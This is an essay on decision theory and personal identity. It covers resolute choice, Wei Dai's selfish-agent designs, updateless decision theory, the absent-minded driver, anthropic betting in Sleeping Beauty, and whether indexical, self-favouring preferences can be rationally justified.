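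Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much this commits them to. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink. A million dollars would be well worth the illness, but by the afternoon you will gain nothing by drinking. If you can see tonight that you won't drink, you can't intend to, so you don't get the money.

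Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should form the intention and then drink the toxin. Many people find this absurd, even if they think the worker should stick to her retirement plan. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni takes from Hedden a view of rationality on which the intention you formed the night before gives you no reason in the afternoon to make yourself ill.

Michael Bratman's version of resoluteness is more modest. He thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a faultless plan, and that one should consider how one will look back on one's choice when the plan is over. The worker who never saves will regret it, so she should keep to her plan to save. Someone who leaves the toxin in its bottle will presumably have no regrets, so this test seems to avoid the absurd result that one should drink it.

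The test is less helpful with the $120. If Anna spends $40 in period 1, she will wish in period 2 that she had spent less. But even if she keeps to her plan and has $30 in period 2, she will then wish she had spent less than $60 at the start, unless she cares more about past spending than about present spending. So the test doesn't single out her original plan as the one she won't regret. It works best when someone's later judgement agrees with the judgement that produced the plan.

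Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think philosophers have exaggerated the importance of resolve. When someone surfs the web while writing a memo, one more second of surfing never stops her from finishing. She needs to stop early enough to finish, but she doesn't need to decide in advance when to stop, or stick to that decision if she made one. This is a sensible account of projects made up of many small steps, but it helps little with Anna's case, where a single choice on 1 December settles whether she gets the $110.

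In his later work, Bratman suggests that when rationality requires people to keep to a plan, they may be under pressure to change their current preferences, not merely to act against those preferences. Someone who could change their preferences at will would no longer need resolve to keep to the plan.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Parfit gives an example in which it is rational to change how one thinks. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he tells the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer work on the man, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. An agent that could alter itself permanently could change its preferences so that threats would never work on it.

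*Where do selfish values come from?* asks what such an agent would do if it started out selfish. Dai describes three ways to design one. In the first, utility depends only on the agent's own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs and maximises the reward it expects to receive. In the second, the agent has a fixed utility function over whole worlds, and the function contains a detailed description of the agent. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone, but after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

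| What the agent's utility depends on | Does it pay Omega after seeing tails? | Is it reflectively consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | No | No |
| The welfare of a person who fits a fixed description | Yes | Yes |
| The welfare of everyone who has observed what it has observed | No | No |

The table refers to Nesov's game, in which an agent gets $10,000 on heads if it would have paid $100 on tails. Before the toss, an agent of the first design expects more reward if it will pay, so it would like to make itself pay. After tails it updates and refuses, as Dai shows in the comments with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin. The copying case is another objection to this design. Commenters also discuss whether the real AIXI would refuse. They point out that it's unclear how anyone would explain the rules to it, since it deals only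 with sequences of inputs, and that it couldn't find itself in any of its world models because it isn't computable.

An agent of the third design refuses for a different reason. It may understand that its payment would have helped someone who saw heads, but it stopped caring about that person when it saw tails. Before the toss it cared about both, so it too would have wanted to prevent this change.

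The second design is consistent because its preferences aren't indexical. A description of Anna fits her whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent keeps giving weight to both outcomes. If the description fits both of her copies equally well, each copy will care about both. But such an agent doesn't have to be Anna. One commenter imagines it in a backpack that she carries, where it would look after her just as faithfully. It would care about her without being selfish in the way that she is.

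Dai thinks people may be agents of the first or third design, or may have started that way and later changed themselves into the second. The third design is the most useful for thinking about self-modification because it includes a history of how the agent became selfish, which raises the question of how much of that history to keep.

### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose an agent of the third design plays Omega's game twice, with one coin on Tuesday and another on Thursday. On Wednesday it knows that the first coin landed tails, but it hasn't yet paid or refused. It can now change its values however it likes.

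| What it does on Wednesday | The first coin, which landed tails | The second coin, if it lands tails | Does it care equally about strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Freezes its present values | Refuses | Pays | No |
| Rewinds its values to Monday | Pays | Pays | No |
| Rewinds its values to before its first observation | Pays | Pays | Yes |

If the agent judges by its present values, it will freeze them. On Wednesday it still cares about what happens on both sides of Thursday's coin, and freezing its values ensures that it always will. It has stopped caring about what would have happened if Tuesday's coin had landed heads, so from its point of view, returning to Monday's values would only cost it $100. In Dai's terms, it turns itself into an agent of the second design, with a fixed copy of whatever values it has at the time.

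Freezing its values makes the agent consistent from then on, but the values it keeps depend on when it freezes them. An agent that had the chance on Monday would keep a wider concern than one that had it on Wednesday, and neither would see reason to change afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, raise a similar problem for AI systems whose users' preferences change. A system that always serves a user's initial preferences may lock them in, however bad they were, and there may be no course of action that is best by all the preferences the user could come to have.

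Dai points out that a person might want to restore her earlier preferences. She might come to think that seeing a coin land tails was never a good reason to stop caring about anyone, and that she ought to correct the mistake. But if that is a good reason to undo Tuesday's change, it is hard to see why she should stop at Monday's preferences, since all her earlier observations narrowed her concern in the same way. If she goes back to before the first observation, when she hadn't yet excluded anyone, she cares about everyone and is no longer selfish.

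This depends on Dai's assumption that the agent started out caring about everyone, which Dai adopts only to have a definite case to discuss. Real people probably didn't start out that way. One commenter suggests that infants first form the idea of a person and then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly other people's feelings affect them. If that is right, there was no earlier time when they cared about everyone equally. A person who "rewinds" would be adopting impartial values for the first time, and would need an argument for impartiality that didn't depend on her past.

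Dai mentions that people might also keep their inconsistent way of deciding, perhaps because they value having one that isn't too alien, but he doesn't conclude which of these options is best. In a later discussion of the same question, Christiano says that, if he could, he would choose to go on caring about his copies after learning which one he was. He doesn't particularly want to undo earlier changes, but he thinks the usual moral and decision-theoretic arguments are strong enough to make people treat their copies quite altruistically anyway.

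Another suggestion is that an agent that doesn't know whether it is the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. It would then pay Omega if Omega made its predictions by simulating people, but it could still be selfish in the ordinary sense. This works well for simulations, but when two people walk out of Anna's machine with an equal claim to be her, there is no original to favour.

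### A weighted mixture

Freezing one's values can look like an abuse of power. One participant in the discussion with Christiano says that if we think of our later selves as distinct agents, fixing their values in advance is a lot like brainwashing people into agreeing with us. We would find it easier to cooperate with other people and with ourselves if we generally respected preferences. Christiano mostly agrees, but thinks these cases are different because the agent's present values are already a reasonable compromise among its later ones.

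He gives a general version of the argument. Suppose your preferences will change into either A or B, and chance will decide which. He thinks it would be worth giving something up to have them change into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. In the copying case, let A be caring only about the left-hand copy and B be caring only about the right-hand copy. With an equal mixture, the chooser values giving 2 units to the other copy at ½ × 2 = 1 and taking 1 unit for herself at ½, so she gives.

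If a coin toss decides which copy gets to choose, both copies stand to gain, before the toss, from adopting the mixture. The mixture ranks the options just as Anna did before the copying, so adopting it amounts to keeping her original preferences. Christiano thinks this makes the argument for preventing the change unusually strong. He is less sure about paying to prevent other changes of preference, unless it is very cheap.

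A reply to Christiano questions how much of the benefit comes from mutual gains. Versions of Anna who could help each other will usually be similar enough to cooperate without any change to their preferences, if they follow EDT. The mixture matters mainly because it transfers benefits one way, from successors who can help to those who need help, and because it changes which successors are likely to exist. For example, leaving the small box can make Anna more likely to see a full one.

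According to the reply, both effects are good on the whole, but they are harder to defend as a compromise. If everyone knows before the copying that the left-hand copy will be the chooser, the mixture predictably leaves her 1 unit worse off and the right-hand copy 2 units better off. Anna thinks this is a good exchange because she cares about both copies. The left-hand copy has no such reason, and it isn't obvious that people care about having been more likely to exist.

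It is also unclear who should be party to the compromise. One participant in the discussion proposes including all the copies that will branch off after the agent modifies itself. But if the modification stops the agent's preferences from changing, those copies will all want the same thing and have nothing to settle. The agent could instead consult the copies that would have existed without the modification, but then it needs a reason to care about the views of copies it is about to prevent from existing.

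If Anna wants to combine her preferences of 1 November and 1 December, nothing in either preference determines how much weight each should get. Suppose she uses a scale on which the $100 is worth 1 on both dates. The $110 is then worth 1.07 to her in November and 0.92 in December. If the two dates count equally, the $100 has the higher total, 2 to 1.99. If November counts double, the $110 has the higher total, 3.06 to 3. Strotz saw this as the familiar difficulty of comparing different people's utilities, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats it as a problem of aggregating selves. The copying case is easier because Anna's earlier concern for both copies supplies the weights.

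### Negotiating with oneself

Selves that exist at different times can't meet to negotiate, but Christiano suggests two ways his creature whose goals change every midnight might cooperate with itself. Tuesday's creature might think that its decision correlates with Monday's, so that being kind to Wednesday's creature makes it more likely that Monday's was kind to it. Or it might think that Monday's creature predicted its behaviour accurately, and repay the help it got.

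A commenter objects that neither reason would move an ordinary follower of EDT who already knows how helpful Monday's creature was. Its kindness can't be evidence about something it has already seen. Christiano agrees that this sort of cooperation works only for agents that follow UDT or are unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. (Tuesday's creature might also cooperate if it didn't yet know what Monday's had done.)

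The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy is more optimistic. Kosoy compares selfishness among copies to hyperbolic discounting. In both cases, copies of one agent disagree about values, and the only difference is that the copies are separated by space in the first case and by time in the second. Humans may well have such disagreements, but Kosoy thinks rational agents should be able to settle them by internal negotiation and so become a single coherent agent. On this view, failing to commit in advance to caring about your copies is always irrational.

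The comparison is good as far as the disagreement goes, but the second claim seems too strong. A person who has no way to commit herself isn't irrational for not doing so, and Strotz's uncertain saver may have good reasons for refusing to bind himself in advance.

Kosoy also sketches how agents might bargain. Each agent first demands the best result it could possibly get, then gradually lowers its demand. When a group of agents can guarantee what all its members are demanding, the group fixes its strategy and the others continue bargaining. For example, the two copies who can each take 1 unit or give the other 2 both start by demanding 3, which each could get only if she took while the other gave. Since they can't both get 3, they lower their demands until they reach 2 and agree to both give, which guarantees that amount.

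Kosoy expects the procedure's result to depend on the agents' initial beliefs and how quickly they lower their demands, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that the result would always be efficient. An agent that lowers its demands slowly can do better than one that lowers them quickly. So even if negotiation leads to a coherent agent, that agent's values may depend partly on which copy conceded more slowly, although exact copies in the same situation should concede at the same rate.

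The same procedure ends almost at once when there is a single chooser, because she can guarantee her 1 unit without anyone else's agreement. If Anna wants the other copy to have the 2 units, she has to arrange it before she enters the machine.

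## Choosing a policy in advance with a utility function that has no "I"

Anna could arrange it by making both copies follow updateless decision theory (UDT). They would then carry out the policy that looked best before the copying, and the chooser would give the 2 units away. But UDT gets this result partly by restricting what an agent can want, because its utility function cannot refer to "I" or "now".

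### How UDT chooses

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) describes the agent as a computer program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and returns an output. The possible worlds are also programs, and they run S wherever the agent or a copy of it makes a decision. The agent's utility function assigns values to the complete histories of these worlds.

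When S receives X, it does three things:

1. It looks through every world for places where its output on X makes a difference, including any predictor that tries to work out what S would do.
2. For each possible output, it works out how the whole history of every world would go if S returned that output.
3. It returns the output for which the histories have the highest expected utility.

Step 2 can be too hard to do exactly. Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the answers, and leaves open how this would work.

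S never uses X to rule out a world. It can ignore worlds that its output doesn't affect, since they go the same way whatever it does, but it doesn't set their probability to zero. In the notation used earlier for the coin and the boxes, the agent maximises

V(π) = Σ p(w) × u(w, π)

and each p(w) stays as it was before the agent observed anything.

An agent like this can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent states ½ at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated would state the same probabilities, because what the agent says after a red ball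 has no effect on its score in worlds where the first ball was white.

In this early version, S picks an output only for the input it has received. Later versions pick the whole policy. Suppose Anna's copies wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize if one presses a red button and the other a green one. The copy in room 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing what the copy in room 2 will press, and vice versa. If both run a program that picks whole policies, it can choose "red in room 1, green in room 2", and each copy presses the button assigned to her room.

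### What the utility function leaves out

Before the copying, Anna has to give the program a utility function. If she writes "the left-hand copy's pleasure plus the right-hand copy's pleasure", whichever copy is the chooser gives the 2 units away. If she writes only "the left-hand copy's pleasure", the left-hand copy would keep the 1 unit if she were the chooser, while the right-hand copy would give the 2 units away and want nothing for herself.

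She can't write "my pleasure" into UDT's utility function, because the function takes only a world's history w, and that history contains two women running the same program with nothing to mark one of them as "me". A centred world (w, t, i) would mark one of them by also specifying a time t and an individual i. Each copy may learn from her input X which woman she is. She can use that to decide what to do, but it doesn't change what she is trying to achieve.

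The same goes for "now". abramdemski and JoshuaFox present UDT as a response to dynamic inconsistency in general, including in hyperbolic discounters who keep snoozing their alarms. Anna could use it to wait for the $110 on 2 December. On 1 November she would write a utility function that discounts every payment by its distance from 1 November. She would still be using that function on 1 December, and it ranks the $110 higher. But if she wrote the function on 30 November and discounted from that date, it would rank the $100 higher, so the result depends on when she starts, as it does when an agent freezes its values.

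### Two copies and two vaccines

These restrictions are there because Dai had noticed that ordinary expected utility has problems when people don't know who or where they are. *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009) describes the following game. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to be protected.

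Suppose only one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. You and your copy can't choose differently from each other, so you both press the same button.

| Button | If only A works | If only B works | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both protected | Neither protected | ½ |
| B | Neither protected | Both protected | ½ |
| C | Original protected | Copy protected | 1 |

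You should clearly press C. But if you describe the outcomes as things that happen to you, "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" seem equally good. You are equally likely to be the original or the copy, so pressing C gives you a 50% chance of each.

The independence axiom is one of the conditions used to derive expected utility theory. It implies that replacing an outcome in a gamble with an equally good one makes the gamble neither better nor worse. So an even chance of A or B should be as good as A for certain, and you should be indifferent between pressing C and pressing A.

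The axiom works for an ordinary coin. If a coin toss decides which vaccine you both get, there is a ½ chance that you are both protected, the same as if you both got A for certain. Only one side comes up, so what would have happened on the other side can't make up for what does happen. But you and your copy both exist, and the value of your getting A depends on what the copy gets. "I get vaccine A" therefore has no utility of its own, much as a glass of wine today had no fixed value for the person who didn't want wine two days in a row.

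One can fix this by describing outcomes for the whole world, such as "the original gets A and the copy gets B". Each button then has a definite value, but your chance of being the original no longer appears in the calculation. Nesov explains in a comment that your ignorance instead limits which strategies you can choose from, because a strategy must prescribe the same act in any two situations you can't tell apart. *SUDT*, a simplified version of UDT for problems like this one, needs only a list of worlds with their probabilities, the situations an agent could be in, the acts available, and a utility function that ranks the results. It doesn't need a probability that the agent is a particular person.

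### A driver who forgets the first exit

Adopting a non-indexical utility function and otherwise reasoning as usual doesn't seem to guarantee consistency, even when there is no predictor or coin toss. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a problem that illustrates this. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads somewhere dreadful, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he will have to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he gets to one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

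He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but he can plan to drive on with some probability p at each. This is worth

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

to him, which is highest when p is 2/3. The plan is worth 4/3.

Now he is at an exit. If he follows the plan, he is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. So it seems reasonable for him to think that he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders and looks for a new probability q of driving on, to use from here onwards. If he is at the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. His expected payoff is

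3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

which is highest when q is 1/3. He now wants to leave the motorway twice as often as he planned, though all he has learned is that he has reached an exit, which he knew would happen. If he always reasons this way, he will drive on with probability 1/3 at both exits and average only 1.

He might notice that the 3/5 is out of date, since it assumes he drives on with probability 2/3. If he corrects it and reconsiders until nothing changes, he will end up driving on with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from following his plan.

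Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he is trying to choose too much at once. A driver at an exit controls only what he does there. What he does at the other exit is a separate decision, which he has to take as given, even though he expects to reason the same way there. Suppose he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first one now, driving on is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, so choosing q is worth 2q. His expected payoff is then

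3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6

whatever q is. He has no reason to depart from his plan. Moreover, 2/3 is the only probability with this property. If he expected to drive on less often than that at the other exit, he would want to drive on for certain at this one, and if he expected to drive on more often, he would want to leave.

Their reply removes the contradiction, but planning is still sometimes necessary. If the three payoffs were 1, 0 and 2, a driver at an exit would have no reason to change from either "always leave", which is worth 1, or "always drive on", which is worth 2. A driver who is used to leaving can see from the bar that he should always drive on, but he can't discover this by considering one exit at a time.

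UDT maximises 4p − 3p², so it needs neither calculation from the road. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* points out that, unusually, the driver's choice affects how many times he has to choose. His probability of being at the first exit therefore can't be settled before he has a policy. His preferences don't cause this problem, since he wants to get home whichever exit he is at.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

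In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the number of decisions depends on a coin toss instead of on what the agent does. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday.

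Halfers say that when she wakes up, the probability that the coin landed heads is ½, because she already knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. Thirders say it is ⅓, because she could be in any of three awakenings that feel the same, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes neither side and asks how Sleeping Beauty should bet. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. (Armstrong makes the seller a machine so that an altruist needn't worry about its profits.) On Sunday she can decide the highest price x she will pay. If the coin lands tails, she will buy the coupon twice, so the price she should choose depends on how she combines the outcomes of the two awakenings.

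| How she counts gains | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Averages them | −x | 1 − x | ½ − x | ½ |

An agent that would spend all the money on some cause, and doesn't care about anyone's welfare, including its own, should add up the gains. So should an altruist who cares about the total welfare of her copies. An altruist who cares about their average welfare should pay only ½. These calculations use the coin's probability of ½, a utility function, and the fact that Beauty will do the same thing each time, but not a probability of being awake on Monday or Tuesday.

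The argument so far relies on the principle that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. In another version of the problem, a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, so that principle isn't enough. Armstrong adds another, that people who face the same choices with the same consequences should decide in the same way, however the situation came about. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday. It would be strange for her to pay to recover those memories just to help her decide about the coupon.

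How Beauty bets says little about whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Suppose she adds up gains. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that on tails she buys twice, and pays up to 2/3. A thirder who follows CDT considers only the coupon in front of her, gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also pays up to 2/3. But a thirder who follows EDT counts the extra awakening once in her probability and again in her winnings:

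⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x = 0

so she pays up to 4/5. At a price of 75p, which she would accept, she loses an average of 12.5p by her own Sunday standards.

### Is it only a matter of taste?

On Armstrong's approach, halfers and thirders differ in how they care about their copies. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, says this seems to sidestep the problem, and asks whether the approach is right and, if so, where the preferences would come from. Beauty doesn't seem to be wondering how much she cares about anybody when she wonders how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

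Armstrong has a good answer for this coin. If the experimenters ran the experiment 1,000 times, Beauty would wake up about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If she guessed "tails" every time, she would be right in two thirds of her awakenings and in half of the experiments. Halfers and thirders agree on both figures, and it is unclear what else they could disagree about.

AlephNeil nevertheless argues in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that once an agent's strategy is fixed, such probabilities have definite values whatever the agent wants. Suppose each awakening happens at a random time between eight and nine. When Beauty sees from a clock that it is 8.17, she learns that 8.17 is one of the times she wakes up. This is twice as likely if she wakes up twice, so the probability of heads falls to ⅓.

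A halfer can instead say that Beauty has learned the time of *this* awakening, and that an awakening picked at random is as likely to be at 8.17 after heads as after tails. AlephNeil admits to having no absolute justification for the first description, except that it gives the best results if Beauty earns a score for accuracy at every awakening and adds the scores up. But a thirder would add them up anyway. If Beauty averaged the scores within each experiment, ½ would score best.

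Averaging also has an odd consequence of its own. Suppose there are n other people in the world whose welfare Beauty includes in the average, though the bet doesn't affect them. Armstrong's calculation then gives a highest price of

2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n)

This is ½ if there are no other people, 4/7 if there is one, and close to 2/3 if there are many. It would be absurd for the probability of tails to depend on the number of other people, but it is only peculiar for a preference to do so, and Armstrong notes that this is a familiar difficulty with caring about average welfare. Treating the numbers as preferences therefore makes them easier to accept, but it gives Beauty no advice about which preferences to have.

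### Putting selfishness back

Most people aren't dedicated to a cause or equally concerned about all their copies. For a selfish Beauty, Armstrong first gave a price of ½, reasoning that a pound for each person is worth the same to a selfish agent as to one who averages. Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues that the right price is 2/3. The argument takes the version where a machine creates the people and adds a gnome to each of the two cells before the coin toss. On heads, the machine puts one person in the first cell, and on tails it puts one in each. The gnomes don't know which cell they are in. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises them.

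A gnome starts with four equally likely possibilities, because it could be in either cell and the coin could land either way. In three of them, its cell contains a person, and the coin lands tails in two of those three. So when the gnome sees a person, it updates in the ordinary way to a probability of 2/3 for tails and advises paying up to 2/3. A selfish person seems to have no good reason to ignore this advice.

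A gnome that reasoned this way would give bad advice to an altruist who adds up everyone's gains, recommending that she pay up to 4/5. A commenter explains that it has forgotten about the gnome in the empty cell. On heads, the gnome in the occupied cell gives the same advice and its person loses money. An altruist would still care about that loss if her own cell were empty, but a selfish person wouldn't, so the gnome leaves out nothing that matters to a selfish person.

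Armstrong's 2017 paper allows for both prices by distinguishing two kinds of selfishness. The two possible people, Beauty and Snow White, are exactly alike, and on heads only one of them exists, who could be either. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only Snow White exists, she counts herself as existing.

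| World | Probability | Value to Beauty if physically selfish | Value to Beauty if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The highest price is 2/3 if she is physically selfish and 1/2 if she is psychologically selfish. To go from these values to a decision, Armstrong needs the further principle that people should decide alike in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same values for each person. He needs it because selfish copies want different things, so they can't rely on commitments made by one shared earlier self. Armstrong suggests that selfish agents could accept the principle as a kind of deal.

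In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness always lead to the same choices, so the everyday meaning of the word doesn't settle which is genuine. But the price of ½ has a defect whichever is genuine. Suppose Beauty is about to see the number on her door. If it is 1, heads and tails are equally likely for either kind of selfish agent, and the coupon will be worth 50p to her. If it is 2, the coin must have landed tails, and the coupon will be worth £1. A physically selfish Beauty's price of 2/3 is the right average of these, because she is twice as likely to be in room 1. A psychologically selfish Beauty values the coupon at 50p beforehand, though she knows it will be worth either 50p or £1 to her afterwards. She would sell it for 51p and, if she then saw a 2, pay 99p to get it back.

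Larger groups make this worse. Suppose 100 people exist however the coin lands, and a machine tells 99 of them the true result and one the wrong result. Someone who hears "tails" should presumably pay up to 99p for the coupon. But if she identifies with whoever has heard "tails" in each world, as psychological selfishness seems to require, she gains 1 − x on tails and loses x on heads, so she will pay only up to 50p. Evidence would hardly affect her bets in a world big enough to contain someone who had been misled.

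Physical selfishness is therefore the better candidate, and one can write it as a utility function on worlds. The commenter on Beluga's post does this by naming the cell. For the person in cell B, the utility of a world is just the money in cell B. Call that b, and call the money in the other cell c. Then

b = ½(b + c) + ½(b − c)

The first part is a concern for both people, which the person in the other cell shares. The second part is a wish to be ahead of the other person, who has exactly the opposite wish. If the coin lands tails and both people buy the coupon or both refuse it, b and c are equal. The second part is then zero, so selfish people who can't tell themselves apart can agree on a policy.

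Anna's chooser does know which copy she is. If she gives the 2 units away, the first part is worth 1 to her and the second is worth −1, for a total of 0. If she keeps the 1 unit, each part is worth ½, for a total of 1. She keeps it only because of the second part. A single utility function can't represent the copies' disagreement about that part, because the part would need opposite signs for the two copies.

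If Anna waited until after the copying and then froze each copy's selfishness by giving her a function with her own name in it, the chooser would still take the 1 unit. One design in *Where do selfish values come from?* counts only people who have received the same input X, but that wouldn't help because the copies' inputs will differ. A function that adds or averages the copies' pleasures does prevent the reversal, but it makes the copies stop being selfish towards each other. Armstrong seems to expect agents to end up with a function of this kind. A footnote in the paper says that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

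Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that have beliefs about the physical universe and about which computations it is running, including their own. In the comments on Dai's 2023 post, Kosoy says the theory allows something like indexical values, since an agent may care only about its own observations. But if the agent has several copies, they all value one another equally. So the theory can describe someone who is selfish towards strangers, but not the chooser who prefers herself to her copy. Kosoy doesn't count this as a loss, since Kosoy thinks rational agents would commit themselves to caring about their copies anyway.

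Kosoy is more worried about another feature of the theory, which makes the current version hard to apply to people. One way to reconcile it with human values would be to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only the best-off of a person's copies counts. Anna's chooser would then give the 2 units away, since one copy with 2 is better than one copy with 1. But when both copies have a choice, by the same standard it would be better for one to have 3 and the other nothing than for each to have 2. Kosoy doesn't like this solution and would prefer to find a version of the theory that doesn't need it.

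### Dai's later doubts

By September 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the problems Dai had been trying to solve before mostly giving up work on decision theory. The first is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Dai writes that UDT "solves" this problem by assuming a kind of utility function that can't contain indexical values. People do seem to have such values, so they can't use UDT to decide what to do.

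Another item on the list is whether anyone would want to adopt UDT. Suppose that nine tenths of a population follow UDT and the rest follow CDT, and that nobody knows who follows which. They meet in random pairs, and each person either takes 1 unit or gives the other person 2, as Anna's copies did when both had a choice. If the UDT followers give and the CDT followers take, the UDT followers average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units and the CDT followers average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT followers still do better than if they all took, when they would get 1 unit each, but a CDT follower has no obvious reason to switch to UDT.

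Kosoy replied that work since then has made progress on these problems, and that it supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but not the old attempts to formalise it. Dai was reluctant to be persuaded by a theory at such an early stage. They also disagreed about how subjective a solution may be. Kosoy thinks an agent's initial probabilities are bound to be subjective, while Dai would find it unsatisfying if the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of them.

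Later work has studied the stability of updateless agents more than the source of their values. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent keeps its properties over time. Earlier researchers had studied this question for agents that must *prove* that their actions meet some standard, but were hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Armstrong had noticed that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* sketches results for probabilistic agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

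*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that people can give up the independence axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that research on updateless theories suggests the most reflectively stable agents may be the ones that violate it. In the vaccine game, though, the axiom fails only for outcomes like "I get vaccine A". If you compare whole policies by the chance that at least one of you is protected, you are maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, and the axiom holds. It would fail for policies too only if your preferences about one possible world depended on what happens in another. Dai's 2009 version of UDT allows this, because its utility function can rank combinations of histories as well as single ones. An agent with such a utility function might want humanity to flourish in at least one possible world, and care much less about whether it flourishes in a second.

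## Whether preferences should be indexical

A person with indexical preferences can't use UDT until she gives them up. Apart from any trouble they cause her, we can ask whether she ought to have them. Philosophers have usually approached this question by asking whether "because it's me" can be a reason to care about something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives a reason to doubt rational egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If you claimed that you ought to promote only the welfare of blue-eyed people, you would have to explain what was special about blue eyes. A rational egoist favours one person out of billions, herself, and seems to owe a similar explanation. She could answer that she just prefers her own welfare, as someone who likes anchovies and hates broccoli needs no further reason to buy anchovies. But liking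 blue-eyed people wouldn't justify helping only them. A better answer is that people don't usually ask for more. If Anna says she wants $100 because it will make her better off, hardly anyone will ask why that matters, though they may be wrong not to ask.

### One person among others

Thomas Nagel thought there was more to ask. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, sets out the argument of Nagel's 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*, which depends on the difference between two principles:

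- There is a reason for any agent to promote *her own* happiness.
- There is a reason for any agent to promote *any person's* happiness.

Both principles apply to everyone. But "her own" refers to a different person for each agent, so the first principle gives Anna no reason to promote her brother's happiness. Philosophers now call the reasons it gives agent-relative, and reasons that everyone shares agent-neutral. In 1970 Nagel held that only agent-neutral reasons were acceptable.

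Suppose a stranger is tormenting Anna. She resents it as well as disliking it, and her resentment includes the thought that her dislike gives him a reason to stop. But to him she is just some person, so she must think that a person's suffering can give a reason to someone with no connection to that person. Other people's suffering must then give her reasons too. Nagel thinks that if she denies this, she is failing to see herself as one person among others who are equally real. Someone who ignores her own future makes a similar mistake, because she fails to see the present as one time among others.

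The argument depends on Anna's resentment. A thorough egoist could hate the pain and do everything possible to make the stranger stop, without thinking that the stranger had any reason to stop. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls ethical egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". Few people can believe that their own suffering gives a torturer no reason to stop, so Nagel's argument should trouble nearly everyone. But it doesn't obviously establish as much as Nagel wanted, because Anna resents what the stranger is *doing* to her, and she wouldn't resent a stranger who merely failed to send her $100.

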